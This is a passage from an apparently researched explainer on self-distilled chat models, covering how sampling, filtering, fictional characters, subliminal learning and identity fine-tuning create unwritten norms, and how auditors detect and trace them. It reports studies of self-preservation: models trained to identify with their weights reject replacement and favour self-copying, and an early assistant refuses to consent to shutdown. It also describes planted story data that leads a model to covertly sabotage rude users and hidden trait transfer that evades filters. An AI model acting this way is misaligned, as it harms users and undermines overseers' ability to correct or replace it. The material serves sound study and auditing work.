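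*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, showed that a model can lose a good deal when trained on its own replies. The company sampled replies from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of chat prompts, at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and then fine-tuned the same model on those replies without filtering them. At any practical learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the model got worse at following instructions. Gradually lowering the rate could stop the decline but did not reverse it.

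Thinking Machines suggests that when a model trains on its own replies, each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model a little. The remaining replies then no longer quite match what the model would write, and the mismatch grows as training continues. One remedy is to have the changing model write new replies while a fixed earlier copy scores each word. Thinking Machines used this on Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-following score had fallen from 85% to 79% after training on company documents and chat data. The score recovered to 83%.

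Qwen3 learned to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning, which the company suspects is fragile because it alters only small parts of a network. A base model's norms come from pre-training and may be more robust, but the experiment did not test a base model. Random changes are also more likely to break a precise skill than to create a new one. A developer who finds that a norm has disappeared could reasonably suspect drift. If the same new norm appears in several runs with different random seeds, the frame or the filter is a more likely cause than drift.

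### Sampling settings

Even without a filter or a frame, a developer can change a model by adjusting the sampling temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sorry", at 60%, or "Sure", at 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, "Sorry" rises to 69%, and a model trained on the samples will learn the higher figure.

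Truncation has a stronger effect on rare openings. Under a common rule called top-p, the program keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a threshold, and drops the rest. If a refusal opens with "Sorry" 70% of the time, "Unfortunately" 25% and "No" 5%, a threshold of 90% removes "No". The trained model would learn not to open with a blunt "No", even though nobody had rejected a blunt reply.

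*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, 2026) shows how much these settings can do. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, with altered temperature and truncation. They removed only empty replies and one-line stubs, never checked whether a solution worked, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its success rate on a set of newer problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature alone only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

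Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some, only one word is right and the unlikely alternatives are errors, while at others several words begin equally good solutions. Training on truncated samples removed most of the errors and kept much of the useful variety. This explanation may not apply to manners, where an unlikely word often just reflects a less common custom. A developer who truncates to remove garbled text could also remove the speech of a minority of the model's characters.

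These gains don't contradict the Qwen3-32B result. That experiment left the probabilities alone and measured instruction-following, while Apple's changed them and measured code.

### What a filter does over several rounds

Let w(x) be the keep-rate, the probability that a filter keeps dialogue x. The surviving dialogues follow the distribution

p₁(x) = p(x) w(x) / Z

where Z = Σ p(x) w(x) is the overall share that survives. A model that fits them exactly has this distribution. If the developer samples from the new model, applies the same filter and trains again, each round multiplies by w(x) once more. After t rounds,

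p_t(x) ∝ p(x) × w(x)^t

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs dividing by its total.

Suppose a base model apologises in 60% of its refusals, and a quality filter keeps half of the apologetic refusals and a quarter of the plain ones. Of every 100 refusals, the filter keeps 30 apologetic and 10 plain ones, so the apologetic share rises to 75%. If a model trained on these refusals apologises at that rate, a second round with the same filter raises the share to about 86%.

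| Rounds of filtering and training | With an apology | Plain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 6 to 1 |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 12 to 1 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 24 to 1 |

The ratio of apologetic to plain refusals doubles each time because the filter keeps apologetic ones at twice the rate. Keep-rates of 10% and 5% would give the same table but discard much more data. A filter that keeps both kinds at the same rate neither strengthens nor weakens the norm, however strict the filter is.

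Habits the filter doesn't check can also become more common. Suppose half of the apologetic refusals refer the user to an official channel, compared with a tenth of the plain ones. Referrals then appear in 34% of refusals before filtering, 40% after one round and 44% after two. In the same way, a filter for friendly greetings can favor other habits of the genre in which those greetings appear.

Many developers choose the best of several replies instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Someone draws K candidates and picks one, and candidates with a higher score, or reward, are more likely to be picked. If K is 1, there is no choice and the model doesn't change. One round can multiply the probability of any reply by at most K, so picking the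 better of two replies can at most double the share of replies that follow a norm.

When K is very large, repeated selection has the same effect as a standard kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from where it started. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection correspond to a penalty of strength 1/t, so the starting model has less influence after each round. With no fresh data, the model eventually writes only the highest-reward replies that the starting model could have written. Mixing in original data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original. *SIFR* (2026) describes the same reweighting and collapse in flow models, which developers use mostly to generate images.

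Alternating between filters can prevent the collapse. Falahati and colleagues prove that if a developer chooses at random between two sufficiently different preferences at each selection, the model can settle into a stable mixture of the replies that each one favours. Suppose one judge always picks an apologetic refusal from a large set of candidates and another always picks a plain one. If the developer uses the first judge 70% of the time, about 70% of refusals will end up with an apology, whether 60% or 20% of those in the original corpus had one. The developer's schedule then determines how common each norm becomes, among those the corpus makes available.

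These results assume that the model fits its data perfectly. Real fine-tuning often doesn't achieve this, so the percentages are a better guide to the direction and possible size of a change than to its exact value.

### Traits from characters in stories

The selection formula can only move probability between dialogues that the model could already write. It also treats each dialogue separately, but a network stores what it learns from all of them in the same weights. A habit learned from one kind of text can therefore appear in another. *Story Imprinting*, from September 2026, tested how far a habit can spread this way.

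The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help with something ordinary, such as planning a trip. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the others, both stay polite and the advice is good. All the characters are human, and the Assistant's only role in the training examples is to write the story a user asks for.

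Another model then played users who wanted advice on new subjects, such as a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became abusive and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of abusive users.

The 16% may include cases where the Assistant gave in to an angry user rather than sabotaged them. To check, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a user who had once reacted badly to naproxen asked whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option. A version trained on 2,000 such stories did so in 8% to 64% of replies to a rude user, depending on the scenario. For GPT-4.1, the evidence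 that the habit transfers is good when a third of the stories show it and weaker when only 1.7% do. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 recommended the unsafe option in 3% to 22% of rude cases after training on 100 sabotage stories, but a control version trained without any sabotage sometimes did so too.

Another experiment gave the helper a preference that no one stated. In some stories the helper's fingers stop in mid-air when spreadsheets come up, though its advice is still correct, and in others the helper relaxes at the subject. Two other models checked the narration and removed stories that stated the preference outright. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone.

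| Stories used in training | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose a logic task over a comfort-media task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral body language | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column covers kinds of task that did not appear in the stories, such as hard sudokus and requests for romance novels. The models had learned a trait broader than an opinion about spreadsheets, and a filter that searches dialogues for stated preferences would miss one like it.

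The Assistant was more likely to pick up a character's habits if the character resembled it. The researchers wrote stories about two types of helper, each with its own odd habit when told not to do something. For example, a helpful character would start talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. The Assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the animals to check that bees weren't just easier to learn. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it tended to show the dismissive character's habit instead, so the model had learned both.

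The Assistant also sometimes picked up habits from characters who asked for help. In that comparison, it adopted the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%. A developer who fine-tunes a model on both sides of its dialogues, not just the replies, may therefore be training some of the users' habits into the Assistant.

The experiments with a base model are the closest to self-distillation. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on the stories as plain text, with no chat format. They then used Anthropic's 2021 prompt to make the model act as a helpful assistant, and a different prompt to make it act as Fred, a bored, sarcastic character. The assistant adopted more habits from the helpful characters in all five pairings, while Fred adopted more from the dismissive and sarcastic ones. But transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with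 text resembling pre-training data, and the habits rarely appeared if the trigger came in the user's first message.

Affinity can also depend on a feature that people don't usually associate with manners. In further stories, the helper wore or used something with a university's name on it, such as a sweatshirt or a cup. The researchers filled in the name after writing the stories, so helpers from elite and less selective universities differed only in that name. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities, such as Harvard, in 49.6% of conversations, and those of helpers from less selective ones in 21.7%. It also moved towards the elite characters' moral views. When those characters argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of the model's open-ended answers did the same, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

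The researchers don't know why this happens. The Assistant may resemble such people because it writes like an expert on many subjects. They add that habits like talking about bees fit poorly with the persona selection model, because training on stories about other people is not direct evidence about who the Assistant is, and because no character in the pre-training data is likely to have these habits.

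Another model wrote these stories, and the researchers planted the habits, so the experiments don't show that ordinary self-distillation produces such effects. They do suggest that judging a set of dialogues by its most common behaviour is risky. If 1.7% of 10,000 dialogues contained a helper who turns petty after an insult, as forum members sometimes do, a developer would need to find 170 examples before training.

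### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 as "subliminal learning" and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then chose owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to that model's weights.

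One later group looking for the pattern proposed that some numbers and animal names are linked inside the model, so that making a number more likely also makes the linked name more likely. Another showed that the effect persists without such linked numbers, and traced it to the few positions where teacher models with different preferences would write different digits.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the student could learn a preference from those digits. They measured the average change that the animal prompt made to the teacher's activations, which gives a direction like those in the refusal experiments. When they kept the prompt but removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Training had given the student a similar direction, and undoing the change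 along it removed more than half of the preference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers a related account.

This explanation accounts for why students did not learn to prefer some animals, such as frogs and giraffes. Adding the directions for those animals did not make the original model prefer them either. It also accounts for why a model learns little from a different model's numbers, since different models represent the same idea with different directions.

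The effect is fragile, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained and tested with Qwen's usual system prompt named wolves in 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. When tested without a system prompt, the same student named them in 13%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which compared 30 traits, found that the effect on a single trait varied a lot, but related traits formed consistent clusters.

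Self-distillation meets the condition of a shared starting model, because the teacher is the base model with the frame and the student is the same model without it. The training and test prompts also tend to match, since a chat model sees the same speaker labels in every conversation. A frame that describes a patient counsellor could therefore leave a trace in replies about arithmetic, even though a search of those replies for counselling language would find nothing.

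None of this proves that self-distilled models get norms subliminally. These experiments used chat models that had already been through post-training, and mostly tested preferences for animals. When Nief and colleagues used no system prompt in either training or testing, the setup closest to a chat model without its frame, students named wolves in at most 20% of answers. Framed dialogues also usually show the bot's manners openly, so a student can learn to apologise from reading apologies. A developer who updates all the weights may avoid subliminal learning altogether.

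A researcher could test for this by having a base model continue lists of numbers after a help-desk frame and after a chatroom frame. They could then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set of numbers and compare how often the two copies apologise in conversation.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists several countermeasures. One, inoculation prompting, puts the prompt that produced the trait back into the training examples. In self-distillation this would mean leaving the frame in place, but then training on the dialogues would not systematically teach the model anything, including the behaviour the developer wants. Such methods also require the developer to know which trait is being passed on, which is difficult when the norm is unwritten.

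### Statements about what "I" refers to

Stated facts can also lead to norms that nobody stated. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) describes fine-tuning five open-weight models on answers to questions about identity. One version of each model learned that "I" means its file of weights, and another that it means the running process. Others learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 dialogues, which another model checked for any stated or implied preference, intention or value judgement.

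The versions then answered questions about hypothetical changes. Those that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the same models had before this training. The increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and only 8 for those that identified with the goal. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the versions rejected changes to the other attributes less often than before, so they had not become more resistant to change in general.

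Hao and Ho also asked the models about making a complete copy of the model that would bring no practical benefit. The original models approved 15% of the time. Versions that identified with something copyable, such as weights or preferences, approved 42% to 53% of the time, and those that identified with a single running process approved 24% of the time.

The training answers specified when the self ends, for example when no copy of the weights is left. This becomes a reason to refuse if the model also assumes that ending is bad, an assumption common in human writing. The norm may therefore combine a fact from the fine-tuning data with an attitude from the corpus, though the study didn't test where the attitude came from. The study also used LoRA and only one random seed per version, and measured choices between set options instead of actions. Some of the starting models were instruction-tuned,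 so a base model might respond differently.

Developers of self-distilled models often need to supply this kind of fact about the model, as Sun and colleagues did for Dromedary. If they don't, the model has to take its self-description from the corpus. In a recent corpus, that description may well be ChatGPT's, and the model may also take from it some norms about being corrected or replaced.

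## Finding the norms in the dialogues and in the trained model

A developer who self-distils a chat model without written rules may not know which norms the model follows. The developer has to find those norms before asking where they came from, and can do so by reading the training dialogues, testing the finished model or measuring its activations. Each method is easier when someone has written down how the model should behave.

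### Auditing against a written standard

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, audited 16 chat models against the documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set out rules for their models' behaviour. For each of the 118 statements in the documents, GPT-4.1 proposed situations where the statement would matter and turned them into prompts. The group kept 20 prompts per statement, and a judge model decided whether each response complied. In the main comparison, a model from each company answered the prompts about that company's document and judged its own responses. Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

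One of OpenAI's statements asks for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT models mostly complied. Anthropic's models complied more with OpenAI's document overall but did poorly on this statement, because many of their refusals were long and could sound judgemental. Apologising before declining is therefore a written norm for OpenAI. If a self-distilled model learned the same habit from ChatGPT's replies on the web, the norm would be unwritten, and the developer would have no statement to check the model against.

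The wording of a standard can also mislead the judges. Under another of OpenAI's statements, the model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR would have helped prevent the harm.

Ahmed and colleagues note that their method requires a written document. Without one, an auditor doesn't know which situations to test and can't call any response a failure. Someone could still test a self-distilled model against OpenAI's document, as the group did with models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This would show which of OpenAI's rules the model follows, but it would miss every norm that OpenAI left out.

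### Inferring rules from behaviour

Other methods infer rules from behaviour. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the method keeps those that most often pick the marked response. To test the final list, the researchers give it to a model and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

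Self-distilled dialogues don't come in such pairs, but a developer could make some. Pairing a reply that the filter kept with one it discarded would show what the filter selects for. Pairing replies that the base model wrote with and without the frame would show what the frame added.

The method can find habits that nobody asked for. In one set of human choices, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs but matched the human choice in 73% of those. By default, the method drops any principle that applies to less than 10% of the data, so it would miss most norms about rare situations such as insults. Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can fit the choices without being the reason for them, and that several different lists of principles may fit equally well.

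Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, sampled 700,000 ordinary conversations that people had with Claude during eight days in February 2025. They removed those where the reply was mainly factual, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that each reply stated or implied. It found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

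A label like "professionalism" is vaguer than a norm, since it doesn't specify when Claude apologises or what it declines. Claude stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted, but it strongly resisted in only 3.0% of conversations. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, though reviewers can spot wrong labels more easily than missing ones. To protect privacy, the group removed details that appeared in only one or a few conversations, which could hide very rare norms. The method needs a model that already has many users, but a developer could apply the same steps to training dialogues before release.

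*Where do LLM values come from* uses a fixed test of 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model rates how far each reply favours either value, and a statistical model uses the ratings to rank the values, much as chess ratings rank players. For many commercial models, the ranking depended strongly on how readily the model refused requests. A long list of values may therefore reflect only a few underlying norms.

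### How many dialogues someone has to read

Suppose a norm is visible in a share p of the training dialogues, and someone reads n of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a norm visible in 0.5% of dialogues, this reaches 95% when n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), or about 600.

| Share of dialogues that show the norm | Dialogues to read for a 95% chance of one example |
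|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One example is seldom enough, because a single curt reply looks like an accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five examples of the norm that appears in 0.5% of dialogues, someone would have to read about 1,830 dialogues. These figures assume that the reader notices every example. A reader who notices only half of them would have to read about 1,200 dialogues for a 95% chance of finding even one.

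Choosing dialogues by situation saves a lot of reading. Suppose 1% of dialogues contain an insult, and the Assistant turns curt in half of those. The norm is visible in 0.5% of all dialogues, but reading five dialogues with insults gives a 97% chance of seeing it. This works only if the auditor already suspects that insults matter.

A language model can check every dialogue for a suspected norm, but it will flag some that don't show it. If 50 of 10,000 dialogues show the norm, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will return 244 dialogues, only 45 of them real examples. A person could check those in a day or two, but would have to do so again for every suspected norm.

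### Norms of omission

Norms of omission, such as never criticising the company that runs the chatbot, are even harder to find. No single dialogue can establish such a norm, and only dialogues where the Assistant had a reason to criticise the company count as evidence. Suppose an auditor reads 600 dialogues, 12 of which give the Assistant such a reason, and a speaker without the norm would have a 20% chance of criticising the company in each of those 12. That speaker would still have a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of never criticising it, so the lack of criticism is only moderate evidence of a norm.

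The auditor can get better evidence by asking questions where a norm could affect the answer. For example, they could ask the finished model about the weaknesses of the company's product and then of a competitor's, changing only the name. A hundred such pairs would show any consistent difference quite clearly.

Methods that label what appears in a conversation won't show that a criticism is missing. Inverse Constitutional AI can detect the omission only if one response in a pair contains the criticism. An auditor also needs a baseline, such as the base model's replies under a forum frame, because every set of dialogues omits many things that nobody would expect it to include. A help-desk frame might well produce this omission, since support agents rarely criticise their employer to customers, but that is conjecture.

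### Predicting traits before training

Even a careful reader of the training data may fail to predict its effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for small datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unexpected behaviour. They collected 6,575 of these, each with about 150 requests and replies. Together they cover eight behaviours. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

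The group then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers, who tried to pick the behaviour each would produce. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so a random guess would have been right 50% of the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. When the only correct answer was the behaviour each dataset was built to produce, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the effects of ordinary dialogues should be easier to predict. Some datasets also failed to produce their behaviour when the group trained on them again.

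An alternative is to look at how the model represents the data. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like the refusal directions and the Assistant Axis, a persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure for finding one needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when prompted to show the trait and when prompted to suppress it.

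To check a dataset, an auditor compares each training reply with the reply the model would naturally give to the same request. The auditor subtracts the natural reply's activations from the training reply's and measures how far the difference points along the vector. If the average is clearly positive, training will probably strengthen the trait. In self-distillation, the natural reply is what the base model writes without the frame, so the auditor would learn which traits the frame had added.

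According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues' vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. *Where do LLM values come from* tested a version of the method on a broader range of models and values. Its predictions were generally better than chance, but it calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Part of the success may come from predicting a single change, in how often the model refuses. Activations did help predict how a dataset of buggy code would affect values, which comparing the texts alone could not do. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole.

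The methods failed for the first stage of OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning, which is the closest case to self-distillation because it started from the base model. According to the study, comparing training replies with natural ones may be less informative when training starts from a base model. The standard procedure also finds no usable vector for some traits, although *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that an auditor can sometimes use one from a related fine-tuned model.

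Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a more direct simulation. They averaged a model's activations over a training set. Then, without training the model, they added that average to its activations while it answered questions, and recorded how its answers changed. The training sets carried hidden preferences of the kind that subliminal learning passes on, which neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

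| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of change for three of the four targets, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was badly wrong about New York City. The figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the group tried several strengths and reported the best result. The main limitation for finding unwritten norms is that the auditor must know what to ask. An auditor who never asks about pandas won't find a preference for them, and computing a persona vector likewise requires naming a trait.

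Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem in principle, because the differences may suggest what to look for. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that broad training of the kind used for chat models leaves "minimal or no detectable traces" in the differences it measured. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a technique that subtracts one model's scores for each possible next word from the other's and exaggerates the difference while the model writes. This makes rare new behaviours appear more often, so an auditor can find them by reading fewer replies. The technique would not reveal norms that the base model already followed to the same extent.

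### When the judge shares the norm

Most of these methods use a language model to interpret the data, and the model's own norms may bias its interpretation. For example, a judge model that always apologises before refusing may not report apologies as a norm. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in conversations because its training emphasised it, but add that Claude may also be better at recognising the principles behind its own replies.

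*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters, using six models and three sets of human preferences. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time, so the models seem to interpret the same words differently. Different models also drew different principles from the same data, and these sets of principles reproduced the human choices about equally well.

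Even with a fixed list of principles, the result depended on how the judge combined them. A model that read the whole list made the same choice as a simple majority vote of the principles in 73% of cases, or 78% after the group rewrote the vaguer ones. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the model fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. This can make a list seem to explain the data better than it does.

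A judge can also apply norms poorly when they conflict with its default judgments. Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human choices, so that the less popular response counted as the better one, and derived principles from the reversed set. With these principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

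Using several judges helps if their biases differ, but models trained on similar web text, or on each other's output, may all overlook the same norm. Human coders have different expectations, but they miss things too. Ye and colleagues excluded the answers of four of the original 25 researchers in their study, who had failed to identify a behaviour that one dataset showed openly.

A better check is to plant norms and see whether the audit finds them. Findeis and colleagues built three sets of 30 pairs from known rules. One set followed rules that most models share, such as preferring polite answers, and another reversed those rules. The third used arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The method often recovered principles close to the planted ones. The reversed and arbitrary sets are more informative, because a judge could choose the polite answers without learning anything from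 the data.

A developer could plant several norms in a copy of the self-distilled dialogues and count how many the auditors find. Some norms would appear at a rate of 0.5%, and at least one would be an omission. The auditors shouldn't know which norms were planted or how many. Finding them may take a lot of work. *Diff Mining* mentions a contest to uncover 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed even after tens of hours of researchers' time.

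### From describing a norm to showing what it causes

A rule can fit every dialogue and still be wrong. Suppose the Assistant apologises whenever it declines a request, and the users in those dialogues always sound disappointed. The rule might be "apologise when declining" or "apologise to disappointed users". An auditor could tell them apart by sending the model cheerful requests that it has to decline and disappointed messages that it can help with, then checking which get an apology.

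A model's behaviour on new subjects may follow a regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five chat models on unsafe advice or flattery about one subject, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared with other subjects. Across models and most training settings, the two rates roughly followed a straight line after a transformation:

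Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the trait and the pair of subjects. Suppose, with invented values, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that shows the behaviour in 50% of replies on the trained subject would show it in about 31% on the new one, and a model at 84% would show it in about 62%.

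The group then predicted the rates for each model from a line fitted to the other models. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Flattery spread to new subjects at almost full strength. Unsafe advice spread less, and less still when the group trained only the last few layers of the network. If apologies behave like flattery, a developer who counts them in replies about laptops could make a good guess at how often they appear in replies about cooking. But the study covered only two traits, and all its models had already been through post-training.

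Predicting a behaviour doesn't show what caused it, so testing a suspected cause requires changing it. *Where do LLM values come from* describes fine-tuning a model on only the safer half of a set of conversations. The model became safer than one trained on the whole set, despite seeing fewer examples, so the opposing half had apparently been limiting the improvement in safety.

A developer could test the apologies in the same way, by deleting them from the refusals in the training dialogues, fine-tuning the base model again and trying new requests. If the new model stops apologising, the deleted apologies probably caused the habit. If it still apologises, the habit may come from something else in the dialogues or from pre-training.

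## Tracing a norm to the documents it came from

To find out which documents a self-distilled model learned to apologise from before it declines a request, researchers can search the training data for the model's wording, estimate how much each document affected an output, or change the data and train again. Searching takes the fewest resources, but only retraining directly tests whether particular documents caused the behaviour.

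### Searching for shared wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's tool for linking replies by its OLMo models to matching text in their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data, including the post-training data, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The program first finds every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data, keeping the longest version of each that doesn't cross the end of a sentence. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These tend to be long and contain unusual words. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch. Finally, it merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the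 whole conversation.

Tracing an average reply takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors, no graphics chips and 40 terabytes of fast disk. The search is quick because the corpus is sorted in advance, so the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

A match proves only that the wording is in the training data, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. The tool is also poorly suited to tracing norms. "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" consists of common words, so the tool would probably drop it in favour of a rare product name. If it kept the phrase, it would show ten documents chosen at random from what may be a very large number. An auditor could instead search for the phrase and count how often it occurs in each genre.

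Two people can also follow the same norm but use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match.

Searching by meaning helps somewhat. In *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), nine models received extra training on a known set of documents and then answered questions about them. On average, the best ready-made search method scored 37.3% for finding the supporting documents in its top ten results, and a program trained for the task scored 52.2%. Those questions had identifiable supporting documents, but a habit such as apologising does not.

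### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. Let z be a document and f the log-probability of a reply. The estimated change in f from adding one more copy of z to the training data is

Δf ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

N is the number of training documents, θ is the model's weights, and L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z. ∇ is a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each weight increases slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces weight changes that would make the model much worse at predicting the other documents. The superscript ᵀ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products, which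 gives a single number. The formula estimates how an extra copy of the document would change the weights, and how that change would affect the reply.

H has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some of the test replies came from conversations with an early Anthropic assistant, including one in which the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down.

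For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages for that reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data. This result is some of the best evidence that attribution can link an assistant's behaviour to a recognisable genre.

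The group analysed base models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply. Their results therefore show how a base model became able to write such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it. This is useful for understanding a self-distilled model, because its training dialogues are samples of what the base model could write.

They also found that influence was spread over many passages. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. An influence of 1 would multiply a reply's probability by about 2.7. For the eight replies they plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1.

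Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model apologises in 20% of refusals and that one document has an influence of 0.01 on the log-probability of the apology. A second copy of that document would raise the rate to about 20.2%, which nobody would notice. Second copies of a hundred such documents would raise it to about 54% if their effects on the log-probability added up. An auditor who looks for a single source could therefore miss a large combined effect.

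### Whether influential documents are the right ones

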